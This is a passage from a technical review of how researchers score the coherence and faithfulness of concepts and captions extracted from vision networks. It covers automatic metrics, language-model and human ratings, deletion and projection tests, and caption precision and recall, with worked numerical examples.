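| Standard, about 12 active concepts per patch | 43.4 | 15.4 | 0.338 | 0.561 |
| About 6 active concepts per patch | 39.9 | 16.0 | 0.355 | 0.570 |
| About 128 active concepts per patch | 50.2 | 13.1 | 0.332 | 0.550 |
| Without smoothing of neighbouring features | 43.2 | 11.8 | 0.219 | 0.442 |
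| Ordinary autoencoder with an ℓ1 penalty | 48.0 | 2.8 | 0.688 | 0.315 |

Locality rises with the number of active concepts, probably because each label's best match is then chosen from more candidates. The ordinary autoencoder has better locality than standard CFM but less than a fifth of the consistency. Ranking models by locality alone would therefore favor the autoencoder, even though its concepts rarely mark the same part twice.

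Mencattini and colleagues used a related measure, concept F1, to test Spatial-SAE, their autoencoder that links neighbouring patches. It treats a patch as marked if the direction is active there at all, and computes

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of patches both marked and labelled, FP the number marked but not labelled, and FN the number labelled but not marked. If a direction marks 100 patches, 300 have the label "grass" and 80 are both, F1 is 160/400 = 0.40. The score for a class is the F1 of its best direction.

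The researchers also report a normalised version, which divides this F1 by that of a linear classifier trained with the labels. If the classifier reaches 0.80, the grass direction scores 0.40/0.80, or 50%. This distinguishes a poor dictionary from a network that hardly represents grass. They exclude classes on which the classifier scores 0.6 or less from the normalised score.

Concept F1 is higher when a single direction covers a whole labelled region. But it counts only images that contain the class, so a grass direction that also responds to sofas in photographs without grass does not get a lower score.

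Region coherence uses each patch's whole code instead of a single direction. It measures how much more similar the codes of two patches are when the patches lie in the same labelled region than when they lie in different regions. It compares only pairs that are the same distance apart, because nearby patches tend to be similar anyway. For example, if the average similarity is 0.6 within regions and 0.3 between them at one distance, and 0.5 and 0.3 at another, the differences are 0.3 and 0.2, and region coherence is 100 × (0.3 + 0.2)/2 = 25.

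High region coherence shows that codes change at the borders of labelled regions, but not that any direction has a clear meaning. When Mencattini and colleagues made an already strong smoothness penalty ten times stronger, region coherence rose by a median of 16.0 points, but normalised F1 fell by 43.1 points.

### Ratings by language models

Labelled datasets cover a limited list of concepts, so some researchers ask a language model that accepts images to judge the examples directly. Mencattini and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the seven images in which a direction was most active, each next to a copy with the active region in red. The model didn't know the class or which autoencoder the direction came from. It wrote a short description and rated monosemanticity on this scale:

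| Rating | What the highlighted regions have in common |
|---|---|
| 10 | All seven show one clear concept |
| 8–9 | All show one clear concept except for a single near miss |
| 6–7 | Most show one concept |
| 4–5 | About half show one concept, or there are two groups of similar size |
| 2–3 | There is only a loose theme, or at least three groups |
| 1 | Nothing |

Unlike average similarity, this scale distinguishes a mixture of morels and rockets (4–5) from a single loose theme (2–3). A separate ten-point rating of map quality measures how completely and tightly the red regions cover the concept the model named. If the red regions cover only hubcaps, the rating may depend on whether the model wrote "hubcap" or "wheel".

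On the COCO-Stuff dataset, Spatial-SAE raised average monosemanticity by 0.14 to 0.73 points, depending on the type of autoencoder. These averages cover only the direction that best matched each human-labelled class. On the other dataset, ADE20K, that is at most 132 of an autoencoder's 3,072 directions. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about a typical direction.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoE*, use a language model to describe the examples but calculate the score with a formula. For each feature, GPT-4o gives three short phrases for each of 15 image patches, naming things such as objects, colours, textures and scenes. A smaller model merges phrases with the same meaning. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the phrases that are phrase *i* and P is the number of different phrases, the Concept Polysemanticity Entropy is

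H = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*_P log *p*_P) / log P.

A value of 1 means that all the phrases are equally common, and lower values mean that a few phrases dominate. If there are fewer than 15 different phrases, the method adds dummy phrases, each counted once, to make 15.

The dummy phrases and the three descriptions per patch narrow the range of scores. If all 15 patches get the phrases "shark", "water" and "blue", the published formula gives the feature a score of 0.70. If eight patches get these phrases and the other seven get "burger", "bun" and "plate", the score is 0.85. A feature with two unrelated meanings therefore scores only 0.15 higher than one whose examples all match. In the paper's example, a feature for blue things, including many sharks, scores 0.81.

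Several properties of one thing also raise the entropy, much as several meanings do. Blue sharks in water are easy to recognise as one concept, but they produce three phrases. Yu and colleagues find that the average score rises with the number of layers in a network, and conclude that more complex networks are harder to interpret. But part of the rise could come from features that each respond to one thing that has more properties to describe.

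Wittenmayer and colleagues applied this score to CFM. When the model that writes the descriptions saw whole images, CFM's concepts scored 0.869, compared with 0.926 for the original network's features. When it saw only the active regions, CFM's concepts scored 0.814. The like-for-like comparison is between the two whole-image scores, and their difference is about half of the total improvement from 0.926 to 0.814.

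### Agreement with human ratings

Pach and colleagues tested their score by asking 71 people 1,000 questions, each answered three times. Each question showed the top images of two features or directions and asked which set was more focused on one thing. The majority answer matched the score on 79.0% of questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement was 93.5% when the two scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 55.7% when they differed by less than 0.1.

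The score can therefore separate very coherent features from very incoherent ones, but it's a weak guide to small differences. For example, the best directions in BatchTopK autoencoders 8 and 16 times as wide as one CLIP layer scored 0.88 and 0.92, but people might well see no difference between them.

The entropy score of Yu and colleagues matched human judgments on 75% of 300 randomly chosen pairs of features, with a margin of error of about five points. This doesn't show that it is worse than the score for which Pach and colleagues found 79.0% agreement, because they used pairs whose score differences were spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and a random sample probably includes more pairs with similar scores.

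Yu and colleagues also had both GPT-4o and people rate written explanations of a network's predictions on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Explanations | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier set of human annotations | 3.14 | 2.62 |
| From GPT-4o's descriptions | 3.25 | 3.34 |
| The same, choosing the phrase that suits each image | 5.06 | 5.04 |

The rankings agree, but people saw a much larger difference than GPT-4o did between the first two kinds of explanation. These ratings are of explanations, not the coherence of single concepts, so they are only indirect evidence of how well language models judge coherence. Mencattini and colleagues used no human raters, so the accuracy of their ten-point scale is unknown.

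Wittenmayer and colleagues present the human ratings of CFM's concepts as separate evidence from its automatic scores, although comparing the two for each concept could help to test the scores. More than half of the ratings were "mostly" or "completely" consistent. The study included 92 random groups of images as a control, but the researchers excluded participants who rated one of these above 3 out of 5. The remaining ratings therefore can't show how often people see a common concept in random images.

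Researchers could also test new scores on existing human judgments. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) released more than 130,000 human responses about network units for this purpose, each with a choice, a confidence rating and a reaction time. The paper also suggests training networks directly to score well on an automatic measure that matches human judgment. A network trained this way could learn to exploit any flaw in the measure.

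### Duplicates, missing concepts and circular tests

Most of these scores test whether a concept's examples resemble one another, but not whether they differ from other concepts' examples. The table shows what happens when a method returns the same concept twice, and when it returns a real concept that the judging model or the labels don't cover.

| Measure | Two copies of one concept | A concept the judge or labels don't cover |
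|---|---|---|
| Average similarity, MonoSemanticity | Both copies score equally well | Low score |
| Locality, consistency, concept F1 | No penalty, because only the best match counts | Little or no effect |
| Impurity | Both copies get the same value | Depends on which labelled regions it crosses |
| Region coherence | Falls only if patches in one region use different copies | Depends on whether it follows labelled borders |
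| Ten-point rating, CoE's entropy | Both copies get about the same result | Probably a poor result |

Duplicates matter because people may recognise each concept but still be unable to tell them apart, as often happened with MCD. A simple correction is to subtract a concept's similarity to its nearest neighbour from the similarity among its own examples. If two police van concepts both show bodywork, one might have a similarity of 0.80 among its own examples and 0.79 to the other concept, giving a score of 0.01. A wheel concept with values of 0.80 and 0.45 would score 0.35.

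A low score may mean that a concept is incoherent, or only that the judging model doesn't represent it. Suppose a network relies on a faint noise pattern from one brand of camera. The photographs show beaches, dogs and kitchens, so DINOv2 would probably give them dissimilar embeddings, and a language model might not identify anything they share. An auditor who discarded every low-scoring concept would miss shortcuts like this one, which an audit should find. Labelled regions don't solve this, because nobody has outlined the noise. Doumanoglou and colleagues acknowledge that limited annotations may bias evaluations that use them against methods that learn without labels.

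High scores are unreliable when the same model selects and judges the concepts. FALCON's groups would score well in CLIP's space whatever the network represents, because they have already passed a CLIP similarity filter. As a control, researchers could take random photographs and collect each one's ten nearest neighbours in CLIP's space, without using the network. Many of these groups would pass the same filter. If people or a different model rated the control groups as highly as FALCON's, the ratings would not be evidence that the network's activations had contributed anything.

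CFM smooths its features with DINO, and the C² score relies on the related model DINOv2. Without the smoothing, CFM's C² score falls from 0.561 to 0.442. Some of that fall may reflect the similarity between the two models. But consistency, which depends on human labels, also falls from 15.4 to 11.8, so the smoothing does seem to make the concepts more consistent.

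## Whether the concepts and captions are faithful to the network

Coherence scores are based on a concept's examples, so a concept can score well and still have no effect on the network's answers. A caption can also fit a feature's best examples but fail to predict its activation on other inputs. These problems need different tests. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) distinguishes explanations of which inputs activate a feature from explanations of how the feature's activation changes the network's output.

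Suppose a feature is active exactly when a photograph contains a watermark, but its weight is 0 for every class. "Watermark" is a perfect caption, yet the network doesn't use the feature. If the feature instead had a large weight for the class "carton" and someone captioned it "cardboard", the network would use it, but the caption would be wrong.

### Deleting and inserting concepts

Researchers usually test whether a network uses a concept by removing the concept from the image. In concept deletion, they hide the regions that belong to the most relevant concept, then those of the next, and record the network's accuracy after each step. In concept insertion, they start with a fully hidden image and reveal the concepts in the same order. If the relevance scores are right, accuracy should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

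Vielhaben and colleagues used deletion to compare versions of MCD with each other and with ACE, on ResNet50v2 and ten ImageNet classes.

1. They assigned each part of an image to the concept with the highest activation there. Parts where the orthogonal complement was highest stayed in the picture throughout.
2. They ranked the concepts by their relevance within these regions. ACE has no relevance scores for single images, so they used its TCAV scores for the whole class.
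3. They removed the regions one at a time and filled the gaps with a classical inpainting algorithm.
4. They plotted accuracy against the share of pixels removed, because the methods produce regions of different sizes.

With PCA and the perpendicular version of MCD, accuracy fell after the first concept and then levelled off, so the researchers conclude that these methods find only one relevant concept. Accuracy fell faster with MCD's subspace clustering than with k-means or ACE.

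The levelling off may partly result from the first step. Suppose two perpendicular concepts have activations of 0.8 and 0.6 in every part of a dog. The first concept gets the whole dog and the second gets no region, even if the network relies on both. The test would then find only one influential concept because it allows only one concept per place.

ACE was also at a disadvantage because it ranks concepts for a whole class, so its ranking can't adapt to an image in which the concept that is usually most important is hidden. The test therefore compares the rankings as well as the concepts.

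### A concept that covers the whole object

Vielhaben and colleagues point out that a method could get the sharpest decline by assigning the whole object to one concept. Deleting that concept would ruin the prediction at once, but the explanation would only show where the object is.

Plotting accuracy against pixels reduces this advantage. Suppose a dog fills 40% of a picture, and deleting it lowers accuracy from 80% to 10%. A method with a single dog concept has only these two points on its curve, and the line between them is at 62.5% when 10% of the pixels are deleted. Suppose another method finds a separate head concept that covers 10% of the picture, and deleting it lowers accuracy to 50%. Its curve is then below that line. The finer explanation does better because the head matters more than its size suggests. If accuracy fell in proportion to the deleted area, the two curves would be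 the same, and the test couldn't distinguish the explanations.

A steep curve is therefore good evidence only if it has several steps. Vielhaben and colleagues apply this standard when they reject PCA and the perpendicular variant, but they judge the curves by eye rather than with a formula.

### HU-MCD on 500 images

Grobrügge and colleagues ran both tests on 500 validation images, 50 from each of the same ten classes. They divided each image with SAM and assigned each segment to its most active concept, leaving out segments that belonged mainly to the complement. A concept's importance in an image was the average relevance of its segments. To keep the averages meaningful, they deleted or inserted only concepts present in at least 75% of images, so a shortcut that appears in a minority of photographs probably went untested.

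HU-MCD beat ACE and MCD on deletion. On insertion, it was better than MCD at some points and comparable at others, while ACE did little better than a random order. The researchers attribute ACE's result to the difficulty of starting with a fully hidden image. Vielhaben and colleagues had avoided insertion for the similar reason that it would need very good inpainting to keep the images realistic.

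HU-MCD's lead may have two causes unrelated to its concepts. SAM's segments follow the edges of objects, so deleting them removes more of the object and less of the background than deleting the same number of pixels in blocks from MCD's grid. The methods may also have hidden pixels in different ways. Kumar and Ahuja list grey filling for ACE, inpainting for MCD and masked convolutions for HU-MCD, and Grobrügge and colleagues report that they followed the original implementations of ACE and MCD.

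If the masking did differ, it would put HU-MCD at a disadvantage on deletion and at an advantage on insertion, because masked convolutions usually disturb a network less than grey filling does. Its accuracy would fall more slowly on deletion, which makes its win there more impressive, and rise faster on insertion, where its lead was already small.

A simple control would rank SAM's segments by the class score each produces alone, without assigning them to concepts. If that ranking did as well as HU-MCD's, the results would support the segment scores but not the concepts.

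### What happens when pixels disappear

Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests altogether. They object that nobody knows how to delete a concept completely without affecting others, and that the altered image may be unlike any the network was trained on. A network can behave unpredictably on such images, so accuracy may fall because the image is strange rather than because the deleted concept is important. They cite work in which researchers changed a network's behaviour on unrealistic images to hide its reliance on undesirable features from explanation methods of this kind.

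*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes ROAR, an attempt to repair the tests by retraining the network on images with the content removed. Retraining is meant to separate the effect of losing important content from the effect of seeing unfamiliar images. Work on ROAD, a later method, found that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class, and ROAD fills in the missing pixels instead of retraining. Retraining also tests whether a new network can manage without the deleted pixels rather than whether the original network used them.

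Pixel deletion has another limitation for MCD, which defines a concept as a subspace. The test removes a region, and with it every concept active there. Suppose the livery of a police van activates two concepts. The first has an activation of 3 and no effect on the score, and the second has an activation of 2 and produces the whole score. The region is assigned to the first concept because it is more active. That concept's relevance is correctly 0, so the test deletes its region last, and accuracy doesn't fall until then. MCD therefore does badly on the test even though its relevance scores are right.

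### Removing the subspace itself

A more direct test removes the concept from the activations. If the columns of U are perpendicular basis vectors of length 1 for the concept's subspace, the new feature vector is

φ′ = φ − UUᵀφ.

This is called projecting the subspace out. For φ = (3, 1, 2) and a concept along (1, 0, 0), the projection gives φ′ = (0, 1, 2). If the class's weight vector is *w* = (2, −1, 1), the class's score, excluding the constant, falls from 7 to 1.

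The fall of 6 equals the relevance that MCD would give this concept. In the last layer, projecting out one of several perpendicular concepts repeats the relevance formula, so it isn't an independent test of that formula. Measuring accuracy adds some information because accuracy also depends on the other classes' scores. The test is more useful in earlier layers, where non-linear steps follow.

CRAFT's test works this way, though with single directions. According to Kumar and Ahuja, it sets a concept's coefficient to zero, rebuilds the activation and measures the change in the class score. Their own test of MCD removed only the complement, so it shows how much the concepts contain together but not whether each one matters.

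Projecting out one concept can also damage others that overlap with it. Suppose two concepts have directions *c*₁ = (1, 0) and *c*₂ = (0.866, 0.5), which are 30 degrees apart, and an activation (1, 0) contains only the first. Projecting out the second concept leaves (0.25, −0.43), which has half the original length and only a quarter of the original component along *c*₁. Subtracting only the part that MCD assigns to the second concept would avoid this, but that part depends on which other concepts the clustering returned.

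The same example produces a negative activation. Many layers of a ResNet set negative values to zero before passing them on, so the following layers would receive a value that never occurs in normal use. Setting a concept's coefficient to zero can be just as unusual. If the coefficient is always between 5 and 7, 0 doesn't represent the absence of the concept. Using its average value, 6, would keep the activations closer to normal.

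A control is also necessary, because removing any 44 dimensions in which activations vary strongly will probably harm a network. A random 44-dimensional subspace would be too easy a comparison, since in a 2,048-dimensional layer it contains only about 2% of a vector's squared length on average. A better control would remove a subspace that contains as much of the activations' squared length as the concept does.

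### Effects the network doesn't normally produce

Removing a subspace can have a large effect even if the network doesn't normally use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows the problem for activation patching, which replaces part of an activation with its value from another input. The paper's example has three hidden units, and it works with these values:

| Unit | Activation for input *x* | Weight in the output |
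|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | *x* | 1 |

The output is *x*, and all of it comes from unit 3. Unit 1 varies but has no effect, and unit 2 could have an effect but is never active.

For *x* = 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1). Replacing their component along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2 with its value for *x* = 3 gives (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. This matches the output for *x* = 3, which suggests that the direction holds the input's value, but the patch worked only by activating unit 2, which the network never does.

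Projection has the same problem. Removing the direction from (1, 0, 1) gives (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output is 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0. A researcher would conclude that the network depends completely on this direction.

The paper recommends removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output and repeating the patch. In this example only unit 2 remains, and it is 0 for both inputs, so the new patch does nothing, which shows that the original effect was an illusion. The paper also suggests checking how much the examples vary along the remaining part, since a dormant unit hardly varies. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?* that other researchers dispute the dormant-pathway explanation for one of the real cases.

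Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing the effect of patching a subspace with the effect of replacing the whole activation at the same place. In one language model judging film reviews, patching a single learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. They show that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way.

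They attribute most of the excess to training that rewards ever larger effects, because most of it disappeared when they instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole input. MCD's clustering doesn't use the network's output, so it doesn't create this incentive. Methods that choose subspaces for their relevance are more prone to this excess. PRCA, for example, can return a direction with more relevance than the whole activation.

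### Testing without deletion

Kumar and Ahuja instead leave the input and activations unchanged and test whether the explanation predicts the network's output. This requires a surrogate, a formula that turns the explanation into class scores. Their measure, SURF, multiplies each concept's activation by its importance, adds up the products to get these scores, and compares them with the network's output for every class. They argue that the surrogate should be this simple because people reading the explanation have to do something similar in their heads.

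Two earlier surrogates rebuild the activations from the concepts and run the rest of the original network on them. Neither uses the importance scores, so shuffling them wouldn't change the result. Kumar and Ahuja also gradually replaced the concepts in an explanation with random ones. Measured faithfulness should fall as the share of random concepts grows, and they report that it does so consistently only with SURF. Using SURF, they conclude that many methods with visually convincing concepts are not faithful.

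The same researchers designed both the measure and the check, so the check is not independent confirmation. The standard is also demanding, since it requires a class's concepts to produce the right score for images of every other class. An explanation of why the network classifies some photographs as police vans could be useful without meeting that standard.

### A caption that fits every top image

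Testing whether a caption predicts a feature's activation requires only inputs and the feature's activations on them, not an intervention on the network. Suppose a feature is active on 400 of the 10,000 photographs in a probe dataset. The caption "school bus" fits the 20 images with the strongest activations, which all show yellow school buses, but it fits only 90 of the 400 active images. The other 310 show yellow taxis, yellow lorries and a few other things. The dataset contains 100 school buses in total, so the feature is inactive on 10 of them.

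Oikarinen, Yan and Weng define two measures for such cases:

recall = (active images that fit the caption) / (all active images),

precision = (active images that fit the caption) / (all images that fit the caption).

The table compares three captions. F1 combines recall and precision, and is high only if both are high.

| Caption | Images that fit | Of these, active | Fit among the top 20 | Recall | Precision | F1 |
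|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 100 | 90 | 100% | 22.5% | 90% | 0.36 |
| Vehicle | 2,000 | 380 | 100% | 95% | 19% | 0.32 |
| Yellow vehicle | 400 | 360 | 100% | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |

All three captions fit every top image. "School bus" misses more than three quarters of the activations, and "vehicle" covers many images that don't activate the feature. The third caption is better than both, but "vehicle" would rank first if the captions were judged only on recall. On precision, "school bus" and the third caption score about the same.

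When people judge whether a caption fits the most strongly activating images, they measure recall with a strict definition of "active". Tests with generated pictures, such as SIEVE's activation rate, mostly measure something like precision, because they check whether pictures of the concept activate the feature. Some papers swap the two names because they treat the feature as a detector of the concept, rather than the caption as a prediction of the feature.

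### Sanity checks for caption scores

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng show that almost all existing scores have the same form,

score = *s*(*a*, *c*),

where *a* lists a feature's activation on each input and *c* lists how far the caption applies to each input. Their framework, NeuronEval, covers 18 metrics and evaluations from 19 studies. The studies differ in four choices: the formula *s*, the source of *c* (such as human ratings, existing labels or a model), the unit of comparison (whole images, pixels or words) and the dataset. The researchers add that the evaluation data should not overlap with the data used to write the caption.

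They then test the formulas themselves. Both checks start from a correct caption and damage its labels, which should lower the score.

- **Missing labels.** Remove half of the inputs labelled with the concept, chosen at random. This imitates a caption that is too narrow.
- **Extra labels.** Add randomly chosen inputs until twice as many have the label. This imitates a caption that is too broad.

A formula passes if the score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, in more than 90% of cases. This must hold both for features of real image and language networks and for artificial features that match a concept perfectly. The percentages below are for the real features.

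| Formula | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
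| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fail |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fail |
| Correlation, with half the sample from top activations | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |

Most failures happen with rare concepts. Suppose a concept applies to 10 of 100,000 inputs and a caption predicts the feature perfectly. Adding ten wrong labels lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67, but accuracy only falls from 100% to 99.99%, which is too little to notice. Features in sparse autoencoders are meant to activate rarely, so this weakness affects many of the features researchers most want to caption.

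The CoSy score for generated pictures uses inverse AUC, which favours captions that are too narrow. This is hard to avoid with generated pictures. A test can label the pictures it generated from "dog" as dogs, but it usually treats all the ordinary photographs as negatives, including those that show dogs. A formula that ignores missing labels is unaffected by this error, but for the same reason it can't detect a caption that is too narrow. The researchers suggest measuring precision on generated pictures and recall on real ones, and combining the two into F1.

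They also tested how well each formula ranked correct captions above incorrect ones, using features whose meaning they already knew, mostly in final layers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, F1 0.81 and recall 0.67. Precision scored 0.80, almost as high as F1, even though it fails one of the checks. The researchers acknowledge that final-layer features may not be typical of others. They also have doubts about cosine similarity, because it changes when a constant is added to every activation.

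Passing the checks is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The checks also test only which inputs activate a feature, so a caption with a perfect correlation can still describe a feature that the network does not use.

### Rating images beyond the top activations

Computing the correlation requires knowing whether the caption fits each image in the dataset. Having three raters check each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would cost about $600 per caption. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate the correlation from only 90 images in their crowdsourcing study.

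If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, a random sample of 90 images has a 91% chance of containing no examples of it. The researchers therefore use importance sampling, which makes images that are expected to contribute more to the correlation more likely to be chosen. They predict each image's contribution by putting the feature's activation and SigLIP's estimate of whether the concept is present on a common scale, then multiplying them.

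A correction then removes the bias. If an image was 20 times as likely to be chosen as in a random sample, its rating counts a twentieth as much. The version of correlation that takes half its sample from the top activations lacks such a correction, so it fails the extra-labels check. In the researchers' tests, importance sampling needed about a thirtieth as many ratings as random sampling to be equally accurate.

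The workers also make mistakes. In a trial with 300 images for each of five features that had clear meanings, their answers were wrong 13% of the time. Even a small error rate matters for a rare concept, because false reports can outnumber the true examples. The researchers handle this with Bayes' rule. If π is the estimated chance that the concept is present before anyone rates the image,

P(present | ratings) = L₁π / (L₁π + L₀(1 − π)),

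where L₁ and L₀ are the probabilities of getting these ratings if the concept is present or absent.

Suppose two workers both report that an image contains a concept present in 1% of images. Then L₁ = 0.87² = 0.757 and L₀ = 0.13² = 0.017, and the probability that the image contains it is 31%. A majority vote would treat it as certain. If the initial probability from SigLIP were 50%, the result would be 98%.

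Using SigLIP's estimates for π reduced the number of ratings needed by about another factor of five. But the formula assumes that workers err independently. If workers tend to make the same mistakes, such as taking a wolf for a husky, their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

The main study covered 100 random features from each of two networks, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B-16 vision transformer, with five captioning methods and two workers per image. One of the methods, MAIA, is a language-model agent that runs its own experiments, such as generating and editing images. Each caption had a single concept. The study cost $720, and the researchers estimate that ordinary sampling and averaging would have cost $108,000 for the same accuracy. The first two columns of results use the same initial chance of 1% for every image, so SigLIP doesn't influence how the workers' answers are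 interpreted. The last column also includes results that use SigLIP's estimates.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations (SigLIP version) | 0.178 | 0.151 | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.077 | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.067 | 0.120 |

Linear Explanations comes first on both networks. SigLIP helped to write its captions and to choose the images and the five methods, so the overall average may favour Linear Explanations. It leads CLIP-Dissect by 0.041 when SigLIP supplies the initial estimates, and still leads by 0.028 when SigLIP doesn't. The order of the last three methods is much less certain, since Describe-and-Dissect was second on one network and last on the other.

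The researchers were surprised that the methods based on large language models didn't do better. They suggest that these methods write captions that are too specific because, unlike Linear Explanations, they look only at the strongest activations. They also suggest that the quality of the captions varies more from feature to feature.

Even the best captions predict a feature's activation poorly, since a correlation of 0.178 accounts for only about 3% of the variation. Rating errors lower the correlation somewhat, and a feature with several meanings needs more than one concept. Still, a reader who relied on such a caption would usually misjudge how active the feature is on an ordinary image.

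### Where coherence and faithfulness diverge

HU-MCD is the subspace method that researchers have tested on both coherence and faithfulness. It came first in the study where people matched image regions to concepts, and it did best overall on deletion and insertion. Researchers have also tested CRAFT, which uses single directions, on both, but under different conditions.

The HU-MCD experiments also show that concepts people recognize more easily are not always more faithful to the network. People found it easier to match regions to ACE's concepts than to MCD's, but in the insertion test ACE was close to random, while MCD was comparable with HU-MCD at some points.

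HU-MCD might do well on both the matching and deletion tests because SAM's clean outlines make regions easier for people to match and let deletion remove more of the object per pixel. To test this, researchers could average MCD's original relevance scores within each SAM segment and delete the segments in order of their average score. If accuracy fell as fast as it does with HU-MCD, the outlines would explain the better deletion curve, and the evidence that HU-MCD finds more faithful concepts would be much weaker.

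Captions can similarly diverge from the network. Crowdworkers accepted most of FALCON's words for crops that strongly activated a feature. This is evidence about recall at the top of the activation range. The crowdsourcing study of all activation levels didn't include FALCON, but its results for other methods suggest that captions that fit the most strongly activating images often poorly predict how a feature responds to other images.
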